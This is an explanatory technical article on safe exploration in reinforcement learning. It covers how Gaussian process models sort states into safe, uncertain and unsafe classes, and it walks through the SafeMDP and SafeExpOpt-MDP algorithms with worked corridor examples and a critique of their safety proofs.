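# Classifying states as safe, uncertain or unsafe with learned safety models in reinforcement learning

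## How a learned safety score sorts states into three classes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. Classical methods accept any short-term loss for the sake of long-term gain, as Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause observed in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). This is harmless in a simulator, but a single wrong move can wreck a real robot. Research on safe exploration studies how an agent can learn about its surroundings while staying out of danger, without knowing beforehand where all the dangers are.

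Planetary rovers are the standard example. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) describes how NASA drove its rovers on Mars. At the end of each Martian day, the rover sent panorama images to Earth, where operators picked out hazards and planned the next day's path, typically shorter than 100 metres. A rover that chose its own path would have to judge ground it had never driven on. One way to do this is to learn a statistical model of a safety score. The model uses measurements from places the rover has visited to predict the score everywhere else, with a margin of error. The rover then sorts every place into one of three classes: almost certainly safe, almost certainly unsafe, and not yet known.

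### The problem the agent faces

Researchers write the task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task that unfolds in steps. It has a set of states (for a rover, squares on a map) and a set of actions (up, down, left, right). A transition rule gives the next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that the path to the current state doesn't affect this rule. A reward r(s, a) is the number the agent collects for taking action a in state s, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. In the ordinary problem, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

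Wachi and colleagues add a safety function g, which gives each state a score, and a safety threshold h. Over N steps the agent must

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to g(sₜ) ≥ h at every step t.

The agent knows the safety threshold h but not the true safety score g, which it can measure only with noise and only at the states it visits. Visiting a state where g is below h violates the safety constraint, and reward cannot offset a violation.

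Much of the literature uses a weaker requirement, a limit on expected cumulative cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a common approach and point out that it is not equivalent to staying in the safe set for a whole episode with a set probability. For example, a policy that enters ten unsafe states in one episode out of a hundred averages 0.1 unsafe visits per episode. A policy that enters one unsafe state in every tenth episode has the same average, but ten times as many of its episodes include an unsafe state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven common ways to write a safety constraint, and they place the rover papers under one that must hold at every step with probability one. An agent that learns g from noisy readings cannot quite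 meet that requirement, so in practice the algorithms guarantee that the constraint holds with high probability.

The requirement also applies from the first action. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes this as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general, because safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe, not just the final one.

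### Why the agent needs a safe start and some smoothness

An agent with no information cannot meet this requirement. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) points out that, in a textbook control problem with linear dynamics, no first action is safe for every system the agent might face if it has no prior knowledge of the dynamics. Designers usually address this by giving the agent a safe seed, a set of states they know to be safe before learning starts. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the agent begins in a safe location.

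A safe seed is still not enough, because measurements there must carry some information about other states. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) gives a short proof of this. Suppose the learner knows the exact value of the safety function for every action in its safe set, but these values and its other assumptions are not enough to certify any action outside the set. A learner that must stay safe can then never leave the set, however much data it collects there. If the best action lies outside, the learner falls short of it by at least a fixed amount c* in every round, so it loses at least T·c* over T rounds.

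Every method in this field assumes that g is smooth in some sense. The assumption is natural for a rover, because a wheel that slips badly at one spot will probably slip about as badly a metre away. It is less natural for a cliff edge or a single sharp rock, and Wachi and colleagues explicitly exclude such yes-or-no hazards.

### Gaussian process regression

Most of these algorithms use a Gaussian process (GP). *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) defines a GP as a collection of random variables, one for each point, such that any finite group of them follows a joint normal distribution. A GP gives a mean and a standard deviation for the unknown function at every state, and updates both as readings come in.

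Two ingredients fix the model before any data arrive. One is a prior mean, normally set to zero. The other is the kernel k(s, s′), a formula for how strongly the values at two states are related. According to *The Kernel Cookbook*, a guide for practitioners, the kernel determines almost everything about how a GP generalises from the data it has seen. A popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel, which for a prior standard deviation of 1 reads

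k(s, s′) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the two states and ℓ is the lengthscale. The lengthscale sets how far information travels. Two states one lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.61; at two lengthscales it has dropped to 0.14, and at three to about 0.01.

Now suppose that the agent has taken n readings y₁, …, yₙ at states s₁, …, sₙ, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation ω. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give the updated mean and variance, which for a zero prior mean are

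μ(s) = **k**(s)ᵀ (K + ω²I)⁻¹ **y**

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − **k**(s)ᵀ (K + ω²I)⁻¹ **k**(s).

Here **y** is the list of readings, **k**(s) lists the kernel values between s and each measured state, K is the matrix of kernel values between measured states, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings, and those taken near s normally get the most weight. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks as the readings provide more information about s. The noise term ω²I keeps the model from treating any single reading as exact.

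The second formula does not contain **y**, so the standard deviation depends on where the agent measured and on the assumed kernel and noise, not on the readings themselves. This matters a great deal for safety because even readings that vary far more than the kernel allows do not widen the margin of error. Kanagawa and colleagues therefore warn that the intervals will not contain the truth as often as they should unless the true function is a typical draw from the assumed GP. They advise choosing the kernel, or its settings, from the observed values.

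The agent computes an interval from μ(s) − bσ(s) to μ(s) + bσ(s), where μ(s) is the mean, σ(s) is the standard deviation and b is a confidence multiplier. Srinivas and colleagues and the rover papers write this multiplier as √β, while others write it as β, so "β = 2" means 1.41 standard deviations in some papers and 2 in others.

### The three-way rule

A state is safe if the lower bound of its interval is at or above the threshold h, and unsafe if the upper bound is below h. Otherwise, h lies inside the interval and the state is uncertain.

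As a small example, consider a corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, one unit apart. The prior has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 2. The assumed noise has standard deviation 0.1, the threshold h is −0.5 and the multiplier is 2. Before any reading, every position has the interval [−2, 2], which contains the threshold, so every position is uncertain. Because the model alone identifies no safe position, position 0 has to come from the safe seed.

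The agent measures at position 0 and reads 1.0. With a single reading, the formulas reduce to μ(s) = k(s, 0)/1.01 and σ²(s) = 1 − k(s, 0)²/1.01. At position 1, the kernel value is exp(−1/8) = 0.88, which gives a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.48. The table lists the other positions and, for comparison, a state where later readings have lowered the mean to −1.2 and the standard deviation to 0.3.

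| State | Mean | Standard deviation | Interval | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | [0.79, 1.19] | Safe |
| Position 1 | 0.87 | 0.48 | [−0.08, 1.83] | Safe |
| Position 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | [−0.99, 2.20] | Uncertain |
| Position 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 | [−1.57, 2.21] | Uncertain |
| Comparison state | −1.20 | 0.30 | [−1.80, −0.60] | Unsafe |

Position 2 shows how cautious the rule is. Its mean is well above the threshold, and if the model is right, there is only about an 8% chance that its true score lies below −0.5, but the agent must still stay away. At position 1, the corresponding chance is about 0.2%.

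The agent may now step to position 1 and measure again. The standard deviation at position 2 then falls from 0.80 to 0.34, whatever the reading. A reading of about 0.59 or more raises the lower bound at position 2 to at least the threshold. For example, a reading of 0.8 gives [−0.19, 1.17], and position 2 becomes safe. A reading of 0.2 would leave it uncertain. The literature therefore calls position 1 an expander, a safe state where a good measurement could let further states join the safe class. Repeating this process many times grows the safe region outward from the seed.

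The result depends heavily on the lengthscale, even when the single reading stays the same. With a lengthscale of 1 instead of 2, position 1 would get the interval that position 2 has in the table and would be uncertain. With a lengthscale of 4, position 2 would get the interval that position 1 has in the table, and the agent would call it safe without another measurement. A mismatch between the model's assumptions and the real system (misspecification) can therefore put an unsafe state in the safe class, and the interval would not reveal the error.

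Most algorithms refine the basic rule. Those for rovers also check that the agent can reach a state and return from it through safe states, because a rover might drive into a crater with a level floor and be unable to climb out. Algorithms also differ in how they treat uncertain states. An agent plans pessimistically if it treats them as unsafe and optimistically if it treats them as safe. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) describes the resulting pessimistic and optimistic sets as inner and outer estimates of the true safe set. States in the pessimistic set are safe with high probability, and states outside the optimistic set are unsafe with high probability. The uncertain states are those in the optimistic set but not in the pessimistic one. An agent may use either set for planning, but it may only enter states in the pessimistic set.

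### Putting a number on smoothness

Proofs that rely on g being smooth need a number for how smooth it is, and two such numbers are common in the literature.

The simpler one is the Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the score can change per unit of distance: |g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L·d(s, s′). It can be used to show that a state is safe without a kernel. In the corridor, the score at position 0 is almost certainly at least 0.79. If L is 1, the score at position 1 is then at least −0.21, which is above the threshold, but the score at position 2 could be as low as −1.21, which is below it. If L is 2, the score at position 1 could also be as low as −1.21, so position 1 fails the test too.

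The other number is the RKHS norm. Every kernel has an associated collection of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It consists of the functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel, centred at different states and scaled up or down, together with the limits of such sums. For a function g = Σ cᵢ k(·, sᵢ) the squared norm is

‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ).

As Kanagawa and colleagues explain, the norm grows when the function takes large values or is rough. They also show why safety proofs need the norm. If the measurements have no noise, the error of the GP mean at any state is at most ‖g‖ times the standard deviation there. In that case, any upper bound on the norm is a valid confidence multiplier, and using a multiplier of 2 amounts to assuming that the norm of g is at most 2.

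*Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) explains that the RKHS norm is itself a Lipschitz constant when distance is measured with the kernel. The distance between s and s′ is then the square root of k(s, s) + k(s′, s′) − 2k(s, s′), which is 0.485 between positions 0 and 1 of the corridor. A safety score that fell from 1 to −1 over that step would therefore need a norm of at least 2/0.485, or about 4.1, so assuming a norm of at most 2 rules out such a drop. In ordinary distance, the same result limits the slope of g in the corridor to half its norm, because the lengthscale is 2.

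An engineer may be able to estimate a maximum slope from the physics of a machine, but an RKHS norm has no such everyday meaning. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) finds that a bound on the norm is very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that most algorithms of this type assume a known bound, and that it remains unclear how to obtain one reliably. The proofs are sound, but they hold only if the designer's bound is correct.

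### Safe for one step, or safe for a whole run

With a multiplier of 2, a state whose lower bound equals the threshold has only a 2.3% chance of a violation under the model. That figure is for one state at one moment, and the risk accumulates as the agent takes more steps. If each of 100 steps carried an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in the run would be 63%.

A guarantee can therefore be per-step, limiting the risk of each individual decision, or whole-run, limiting the probability δ that any violation happens. Fiedler and colleagues stress that a whole-run guarantee requires the intervals to contain the true function at all states and times simultaneously, because the algorithm uses all of them whenever it chooses where to go next.

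Srinivas and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by dividing up the risk. The chance that at least one interval fails is no greater than the sum of the chances for each interval (the union bound), so they give each state at each step a small share of δ, with shares that shrink over time so that the total never exceeds δ. For a finite set of |D| states the multiplier at step t is

√( 2 log( |D| π² t² / 6δ ) ).

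For a corridor of ten positions and δ = 0.05, this multiplier is 3.8 at the second step, right after the first reading, and 5.5 at step 100. Position 1 stays in the safe class only for multipliers up to 2.87, so it becomes uncertain. Further readings at position 0 hardly help, because they remove the noise but cannot bring the standard deviation at position 1 below 0.47. With a true score near 1 at position 0, the lower bound at position 1 stays around −0.9 or lower, and the agent never moves. Fiedler and colleagues report that older bounds of this kind can likewise be so conservative that they prevent exploration altogether.

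This derivation also assumes that g is a random draw from the GP. The safety proofs for rovers instead assume that g is a fixed, unknown function with a bounded RKHS norm. Neither assumption implies the other. Over a continuous space, a random draw from a GP with a kernel like the corridor's is rougher than the functions in the RKHS, and its RKHS norm is almost surely infinite.

With the fixed-function assumption, the early bounds were enormous. Turchetta and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ their algorithm never visits an unsafe state on any path it takes, and the proof uses

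β = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ),

where B bounds the squared norm and γₜ, the maximum information gain, measures how much t readings could possibly reveal about g. Put the ten-position corridor into this formula at the second step and the multiplier √β comes out at about 260. No one could explore with that. In their experiments the researchers fixed β at 2 instead, a multiplier of 1.41, and said openly that this aims at safety per iteration and not over all iterations jointly. At 1.41, a state on the very edge of the safe class has a chance of about 8% of being unsafe, even if everything in the model is correct. The theorem and the experiment describe the same algorithm with two very different settings, and evidence for one does not carry over to the other.

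Later mathematics has closed much of this gap. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, restate a bound from 2017 and 2018 in which the multiplier is

B + (R/λ) √( 2 log(1/δ) + γₙ ),

where B now bounds the norm itself, R is the scale of the true noise, λ is the noise level assumed in the model, and γₙ is again the maximum information gain, this time in a version twice as large. With R and λ both at 0.1, the corridor after one reading gets B + 3.3. A function that reaches 1 anywhere in the corridor has a norm of at least 1, so the multiplier is at least 4.3. That is far better than 260, and still too large to let the agent out of position 0.

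How much further the multiplier can be reduced is partly an open question. If the measurement points are fixed in advance, known bounds grow only logarithmically with the number of readings. An exploring agent chooses each point based on earlier readings, which makes the intervals harder to control. Researchers had conjectured that a slowly growing multiplier would also be enough for such agents, but Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that there is a kernel for which the multiplier must grow as fast as √γₙ, where γₙ itself grows as a power of the number of readings. They leave the question open for the squared-exponential kernel and for the rougher Matérn family, which includes the kernel used in the 2016 rover experiments.

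## SafeMDP: exploring only where return is possible

SafeMDP, the algorithm that Turchetta and colleagues published in 2016, combines two earlier ideas. An exploring agent should always have a way back, and an experimenter can use a Gaussian process to identify which untried settings of a machine are safe.

### Keeping a way home

Exploration algorithms typically steer the agent towards states it has rarely visited. Their guarantees assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that most physical systems are not ergodic. A helicopter cannot recover on its own from a crash, and a skier cannot get back up from a valley that has no lift.

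Their remedy was to allow only recoverable policies. Suppose an operator recalls the agent at a random moment. A policy is recoverable if some return policy would then bring the agent home with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level. They write this level as δ, so a higher δ is stricter. Elsewhere in this literature, δ usually stands for the permitted chance of failure. The return policy also can't rely on knowledge the agent lacks. In one of their examples, a way back certainly exists, but it could be either of two routes and the agent doesn't know which, so they count the outward trip as unsafe.

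Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a recoverable policy exists is NP-hard, which rules out a fast general method unless P = NP. They therefore used a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. It takes the average transition probabilities under the agent's beliefs and subtracts a penalty wherever those beliefs are uncertain. In their terrain problems, a move that succeeds with probability p carries a penalty of 2p(1 − p), which is zero only when the outcome is certain. The agent first computes the best policy for returning, then the best exploration policy whose penalised chance of return meets the safety level. The stricter condition makes the agent more cautious, and in one small test world the method overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

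One experiment tested this on a map of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon got stuck in a crater. Over 15,000 steps, the recoverable version learned 2.4 times as much about the terrain as the ordinary one at a safety level of 0.98, and 11 times as much at 0.70, measured by the drop in the entropy of the height map. On ground like this, a safety constraint can make exploration more productive, because a trapped rover learns nothing new. Planning was slow, however. The agent has to replan after every step, and at a safety level of 0.98 each plan took about 5.9 seconds for a grid of 5,000 squares, or roughly a day for the whole run.

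The second idea came from SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm that tunes a system's settings by trial and error and uses a Gaussian process to avoid settings that might be unsafe. Researchers had used it to tune the flight controller of a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers. An engineer can switch from any setting to any other by typing in new numbers, but a rover has to drive across the ground between two locations.

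### Which states the agent may enter

SafeMDP runs on a finite map where the agent knows exactly where each action leads. It doesn't know which places are safe.

Moldovan and Abbeel had argued against defining safety by sets of states. In their example, the same state and action belong to one policy with an 80% chance of return and to another that is certain to end in a dead end. The policies differ in how often the agent takes the risk. SafeMDP avoids this problem because its transitions are known and deterministic, so whether a path back through safe states exists doesn't depend on how often the agent has been there. The agent can therefore keep lists of states instead of solving a large optimisation problem at every step.

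The algorithm starts with the confidence intervals. Let Qₜ(s) be the interval that the Gaussian process gives for state s at iteration t. SafeMDP does not use it alone but intersects it with all the earlier ones:

Cₜ(s) = Qₜ(s) ∩ Cₜ₋₁(s).

For states in the safe seed, C₀ runs from the threshold h upwards; for all others, it is the whole number line. Cₜ(s) has lower end lₜ(s) and upper end uₜ(s). Intersecting never reduces a lower end, so a state that passes a test based on lower ends will keep passing it, and the safe set never shrinks.

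In the corridor example, after readings of 1.0 at position 0 and 0.8 at position 1, position 2 had the interval [−0.19, 1.17] and was safe for a threshold of −0.5. Suppose the agent now measures a surprisingly low −0.4 at position 2. On its own, the new interval of [−0.52, −0.14] would make the position uncertain again. But SafeMDP intersects it with the earlier interval to get [−0.19, −0.14], so the position still counts as safe.

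Taking the overlap is sound if every interval contains the true score, because the overlap then contains it too. If one of the intervals was wrong, the algorithm keeps the error. A reading of −0.5 would have given [−0.61, −0.23], which does not overlap with the old interval. At least one of the two intervals must then be wrong, and the published algorithm has no step for that case.

Next, the agent works out which states it can certify as safe. It starts from the states it was already permitted to enter, written Ŝₜ₋₁, and extends outwards using the Lipschitz constant L:

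Sₜ = { s : lₜ(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in Ŝₜ₋₁ }.

A state is certified if a permitted state nearby has a score high enough that even the steepest possible fall between the two would end at or above the threshold. The Gaussian process provides the score at the permitted state, and the Lipschitz constant limits how steeply the score can fall. The test does not use the model's prediction at the new state.

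A certified score is not enough for entry. Two further operations on sets check the routes:

- **Reachability.** R_reach(S) contains S and every state that is one action away from it.
- **Returnability.** R_ret(S, S̄) contains S̄ and every state in S from which some action leads into S̄. Repeating this until nothing changes gives the states that can get back to S̄ by a path of any length inside S.

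The agent may enter a state in Sₜ if it can reach that state from Ŝₜ₋₁ in one action and then return to Ŝₜ₋₁ through states in Sₜ. These states form the new permitted set Ŝₜ.

### A safe state that is a trap

Arrows in the following graph show the available moves. The agent may already enter A and B. It has just certified that the scores of C, D and T meet the threshold, but U's score is below it.

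```
A ⇄ B → C → D → A
    ↓
    T → U → A
```

T could be the crater floor mentioned earlier, and U the steep climb out.

To find the returnable states, the agent begins with A and B. On the first pass it adds D, because D leads to A. On the second it adds C, because C leads to D. It never adds T, whose only exit leads to a state outside the certified set.

| State | Certified score | One move from A or B | Certified way back | Permitted |
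|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes, through D | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | At the next iteration |
| T | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A conference reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked why an agent that is always in a safe state needs to return at all. In T, for example, the agent's next move must violate the constraint unless it can stand still, in which case it stays safe but will never explore anything else.

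The same construction handles hazards that depend on the move rather than the place. The researchers insert an extra state for each action, such as U for the climb, and give it the move's safety score. Driving up a slope can then have a different score from driving down it.

### Where to measure next

Measuring at every permitted state would waste time, since many lie deep inside the safe region. SafeMDP therefore looks for expanders. A permitted state s is an expander if a score of uₜ(s), the highest the model allows there, would certify at least one uncertified state under the Lipschitz rule.

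In the corridor example with L = 1, suppose the agent has taken a single reading of 1.0 at position 0. As before, the lower end of the interval there certifies position 1 but not position 2. Position 0 is not an expander, because even a score at its upper end, 1.19, would extend the certified stretch only to 1.69 units, short of position 2. The upper end at position 1 is 1.83, which would be enough to certify positions 2 and 3. Position 1 is therefore an expander, and the agent goes there.

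With L = 2, even the upper end of the interval at position 0 certifies only 0.85 units, so there are no expanders and the algorithm stops after one reading. The basic three-way rule would let the agent continue, because the Gaussian process interval at position 1 lies above the threshold. A cautious guess at L can therefore end exploration almost immediately.

The agent picks the expander with the widest interval, where a noisy reading can be most informative. It travels there by the shortest path through certified states, which it finds with Dijkstra's algorithm. It then takes a reading, updates the Gaussian process and starts the next iteration. The run ends when no expanders remain or none has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

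SafeMDP chooses targets without regard to path length, so the agent may cross the whole safe region for one reading and then drive back for the next. Turchetta and colleagues accept this, and their notation counts readings and movement steps separately, with far more steps than readings. The extra travel might be less acceptable for a rover with a limited battery.

### What the theorem promises

The main theorem covers both safety and full exploration. It rests on these assumptions:

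- The map is finite, and each action always has the same, known result.
- The safety function has a squared RKHS norm of at most B under the chosen kernel, and the designer knows B.
- The safety function is Lipschitz continuous, and the designer knows the constant L.
- The measurement noise has mean zero whatever happened before, and its size never exceeds a fixed bound σ.
- The safe seed contains at least one state and no unsafe ones, and the agent can travel between any two of its states without leaving it.
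- The confidence multiplier is the √βₜ given earlier, with βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state on every path the agent takes has a score at or above the threshold. The proof is by induction. Suppose all states certified so far are safe. The algorithm certifies a new state s only if some permitted state z satisfies lₜ(z) − L·d(s, z) ≥ h. The true score at z is at least lₜ(z), and the score at s is lower by at most L·d(s, z), so s is also safe. This argument requires the intervals to contain the true scores. The large multiplier makes this hold for all states and iterations at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

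Under the second half of the theorem, the agent finds everything it could have found, with the same probability. The standard for this is a hypothetical explorer who knows the true scores on the safe seed to within ε. The explorer adds each state that it can certify as safe from those scores and can both reach and return from. It then learns the new states' scores to within ε and repeats the process until the set stops growing. SafeMDP's permitted set will contain all of these states after a finite number of readings, and will never contain a state that an explorer with perfect readings (ε = 0) could not have added.

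The safe set cannot stay the same for long while a state that belongs in it is missing. While the set is unchanged, repeated measurements narrow the expanders' intervals until all are at most ε wide. By then, the lower bound of a neighbour's interval is high enough to certify the missing state, so the set must grow. On a finite map, it can grow only a finite number of times.

What counts as "everything" depends on L. If the true score at position 0 of the corridor is 1 and L is 2, even knowing that score exactly certifies only positions within 0.75 units, and the theorem counts exploration as complete even though the agent has never left its starting point.

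The number of readings is finite but can be absurd. The theorem bounds it by the smallest t for which

t / (βₜγₜ) ≥ C·|R| / ε², with C = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²),

where |R| is the number of states that the perfect explorer would find. Put in a ten-position corridor that is safe throughout, with σ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, and the answer is more than 100 trillion. Most of this comes from the same multiplier that was about 260 at the corridor's second step. The bound proves that the agent will finish. It is no estimate of when.

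The assumption of bounded noise doesn't quite match the Gaussian process formulas, which assume normally distributed and therefore unbounded noise, but a designer can probably accept the mismatch. The Lipschitz constant, L, is a bigger problem. One reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper doubted that the algorithm would be of much use in practice, because L is rarely known beforehand and setting it high enough to be safe slows exploration. The reviewer also noted that L is often infinite for obstacles and for the joint limits of a robot arm.

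Assuming that each action has a known, fixed result is reasonable for a slow rover on a grid, but not for a drone in wind. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019), a thesis by one of SafeMDP's inventors, extends the return condition to systems whose motion the agent must also learn. It limits exploration to states from which the agent can recover to a safe region.

### The test on Martian terrain

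The researchers tested SafeMDP in simulation on a height map of Mars made from orbit, at the same coordinates that Moldovan and Abbeel had used. The area was much smaller, 120 by 70 metres, but the squares were one metre wide instead of twenty. At each square the rover could move up, down, left or right.

The safety score of a move is the height of the current square minus the height of the next one, so it is negative for a climb. The paper gives the rover's limit as a slope of 30 degrees, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel allowed the same type of rover only 5 degrees to avoid slipping. Turchetta and colleagues set the threshold at 25 degrees for an extra margin. This permits a climb of 47 centimetres over one metre, compared with 58 at the stated limit. Going downhill always satisfies the constraint, so the constraint alone does not stop the rover from entering a crater it cannot safely climb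 out of.

The Gaussian process modelled the heights with a Matérn kernel, a lengthscale of 14.5 metres, a prior standard deviation of 10 metres and noise of 7.5 centimetres. The researchers tuned these settings to make exploration both safe and satisfactory. Because the difference between two heights is a linear combination of them, the model also gives an interval for the height change in every move.

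The rover began on fairly flat ground, with a hill it could not climb in one corner and a crater it could not leave in another. The experiment compared the full SafeMDP algorithm with four baselines, three that omit part of it and one that moves at random. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted its first unsafe move.

| Method | What it ignores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Nothing | No unsafe move; explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
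| No expanders | Whether a reading could enlarge the safe set | No unsafe move, but explored only a small part of the area |
| No return check | Whether a way back exists | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Whether a move is too steep | Crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | All of the above | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

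The two middle failures show why the method needs both the safety threshold and the return check. A rover that stays within the slope limit at every step can still strand itself. Without the safety threshold, the return check rules nothing out, because the map of possible moves connects every square to every other. The rover did leave some safe ground near the crater unexplored, because the model would have needed more data to certify it.

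The rover experiment is weak evidence for the theorem because the rover's safety did not depend on the three devices used in the proof: the large multiplier, the intersection and the Lipschitz margin. The researchers fixed β at 2, far below the theorem's value. They used the plain intervals Qₜ to decide which moves were safe, so nothing prevented the safe set from shrinking, and they used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. A well-tuned Gaussian process and the return check kept the rover out of the crater, and the test covered only a single stretch of terrain.

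The test also does not show that SafeMDP explores better than Moldovan and Abbeel's earlier method. The paper argues that separating safety from reachability reduces the computation needed, but two of the reviewers complained that it never compares the two methods experimentally, although it borrows Moldovan and Abbeel's setting. The reduction is plausible because a shortest-path search takes far less computation than the large linear programs that their method solves at each step. How much of the environment each method would explore in the same number of steps remains unknown.

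SafeMDP also has no goal beyond mapping the safe squares. Its safety score replaces the usual reward in a Markov decision process, and the agent gains nothing by reaching one safe square rather than another. One reviewer asked whether the agent must finish exploring before it can use what it has learned, or could do both at once. For a rover with a scientific target and a limited lifetime, mapping every safe square first would be a poor use of time. Two years later, Wachi and colleagues took up this problem with an agent that must learn where it is safe and where the reward is, while collecting that reward along the way.

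## SafeExpOpt-MDP: using all three classes to seek reward

SafeExpOpt-MDP (Wachi et al., 2018) uses the safe, unsafe and uncertain classes to decide where the agent goes next. It has no separate exploration phase. At each step, the agent observes the reward and safety score of its current state and updates a Gaussian process for each. It then reclassifies every state and calculates how much reward it could collect if the uncertain states were safe and if they were unsafe. An uncertain area attracts the agent only if it might contain a good reward or lead to one.

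### Exact definitions of the three regions

As before, lₜ(s) and uₜ(s) are the lower and upper ends of the interval for state s, and Sₜ contains the states that the agent has certified with the Lipschitz constant. The safe region is SafeMDP's permitted set:

Safeₜ = Sₜ ∩ R_reach(Safeₜ₋₁) ∩ R̄_ret(Sₜ, Safeₜ₋₁),

where R̄_ret(Sₜ, Safeₜ₋₁) contains every state with a path of any length through Sₜ back to the old safe region.

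The unsafe region is new, and it has two parts. One is the mirror image of certification:

Fₜ = { s : uₜ(s′) + L·d(s, s′) ≤ h for some state s′ }.

A state s belongs to Fₜ if, for some state s′ on the map (possibly s itself), even the steepest possible rise from s′ could not lift the score of s above the threshold. In the corridor with h = −0.5 and L = 1, an upper end of −1.6 at one position rules out that position and both its neighbours, because the neighbours' scores can be at most −0.6.

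The other part consists of certified states that have no certified way back:

Unsafeₜ = Fₜ ∪ ( Sₜ \ R̄_ret(Sₜ, Safeₜ₋₁) ).

A state can therefore count as unsafe even though its score is almost certainly good. The uncertain region is whatever remains:

Uncertainₜ = all states \ ( Safeₜ ∪ Unsafeₜ ).

The SafeMDP example with the trap shows how this works. States A and B were already safe, C had a way back through D, and T's only exit was the hazardous climb U.

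| State | Certified score | Certified way back | One move from A or B | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain until C joins the safe region |
| T | Yes | No | Yes | Unsafe |
| U | No | No | No | Uncertain until an upper bound rules it out |

T counts as unsafe while U, the actual hazard, may still be uncertain. If U later turned out to be safe, T would move straight from unsafe to safe. The unsafe class therefore mixes states that almost certainly violate the constraint with states whose exits the agent has not yet checked. This mixing does not occur on an open grid where the agent can reverse every move and safety depends only on the square, because the agent also certifies the squares in between. It can occur around a crater, where driving in is easier than driving out.

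### How likely is a "safe" state to be safe?

Wachi and colleagues do not prove a safety theorem like the one for SafeMDP. Instead they give a short chain of inequalities for the chance that a state s, certified from a neighbour s′, really is safe:

Pr[ g(s) > h | lₜ(s′) − L·d(s, s′) > h ]
≥ Pr[ g(s) > h | lₜ(s) > h ]
≥ Pr[ g(s) > lₜ(s) | lₜ(s) > h ]
= Pr[ g(s) > lₜ(s) ].

The last line is the chance that a score lies above the lower end of its interval. For β = 2, the value in all the paper's experiments, this chance is about 92% for a single interval from a correct model.

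The middle step is sound, because if the lower end is above the threshold, any score above the lower end is also above the threshold. The other two steps have problems.

The opening inequality replaces evidence about the neighbour s′ with evidence about s, and the definitions don't determine which is stronger. In the corridor with L = 0.6, the single reading at position 0 certifies position 2, since 0.79 − 1.2 = −0.41, which is above the threshold of −0.5. But the model's own lower end at position 2 is −0.99, which is below the threshold. Keeping the argument at s′ easily fixes this problem. If the score at s′ is above its lower end, the Lipschitz constant guarantees that s is safe.

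The final equality is harder to defend. It drops the condition that the agent has certified the state, citing "conditional independence". This is valid if g is a random draw from the Gaussian process, the settings are right and the agent uses only its latest interval, because the model's probability is then 92% whatever the readings were. But the paper also assumes that g is a fixed function with a bounded RKHS norm, which leaves only the noise random. Suppose the true score at s is −0.6 and the threshold is −0.5. Whenever noise lifts the lower end of the interval above −0.5, the interval misses the true score. Given that the lower end is above the threshold, the chance that s is safe is zero, even if the interval is correct 92% of the time.

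For a fixed function, a correct interval limits how often the agent mistakes a given unsafe state for a safe one. This rate differs from the share of certified states that are unsafe. For example, a rover might assess 100 squares just below the threshold and wrongly certify 8 of them. If it also certifies 12 safe squares, 8 of its 20 certified squares are unsafe.

Intersecting the intervals makes this worse, because lₜ(s) is the highest lower bound so far and has had many chances to exceed the true value. The argument also applies to each step separately, not to the whole run.

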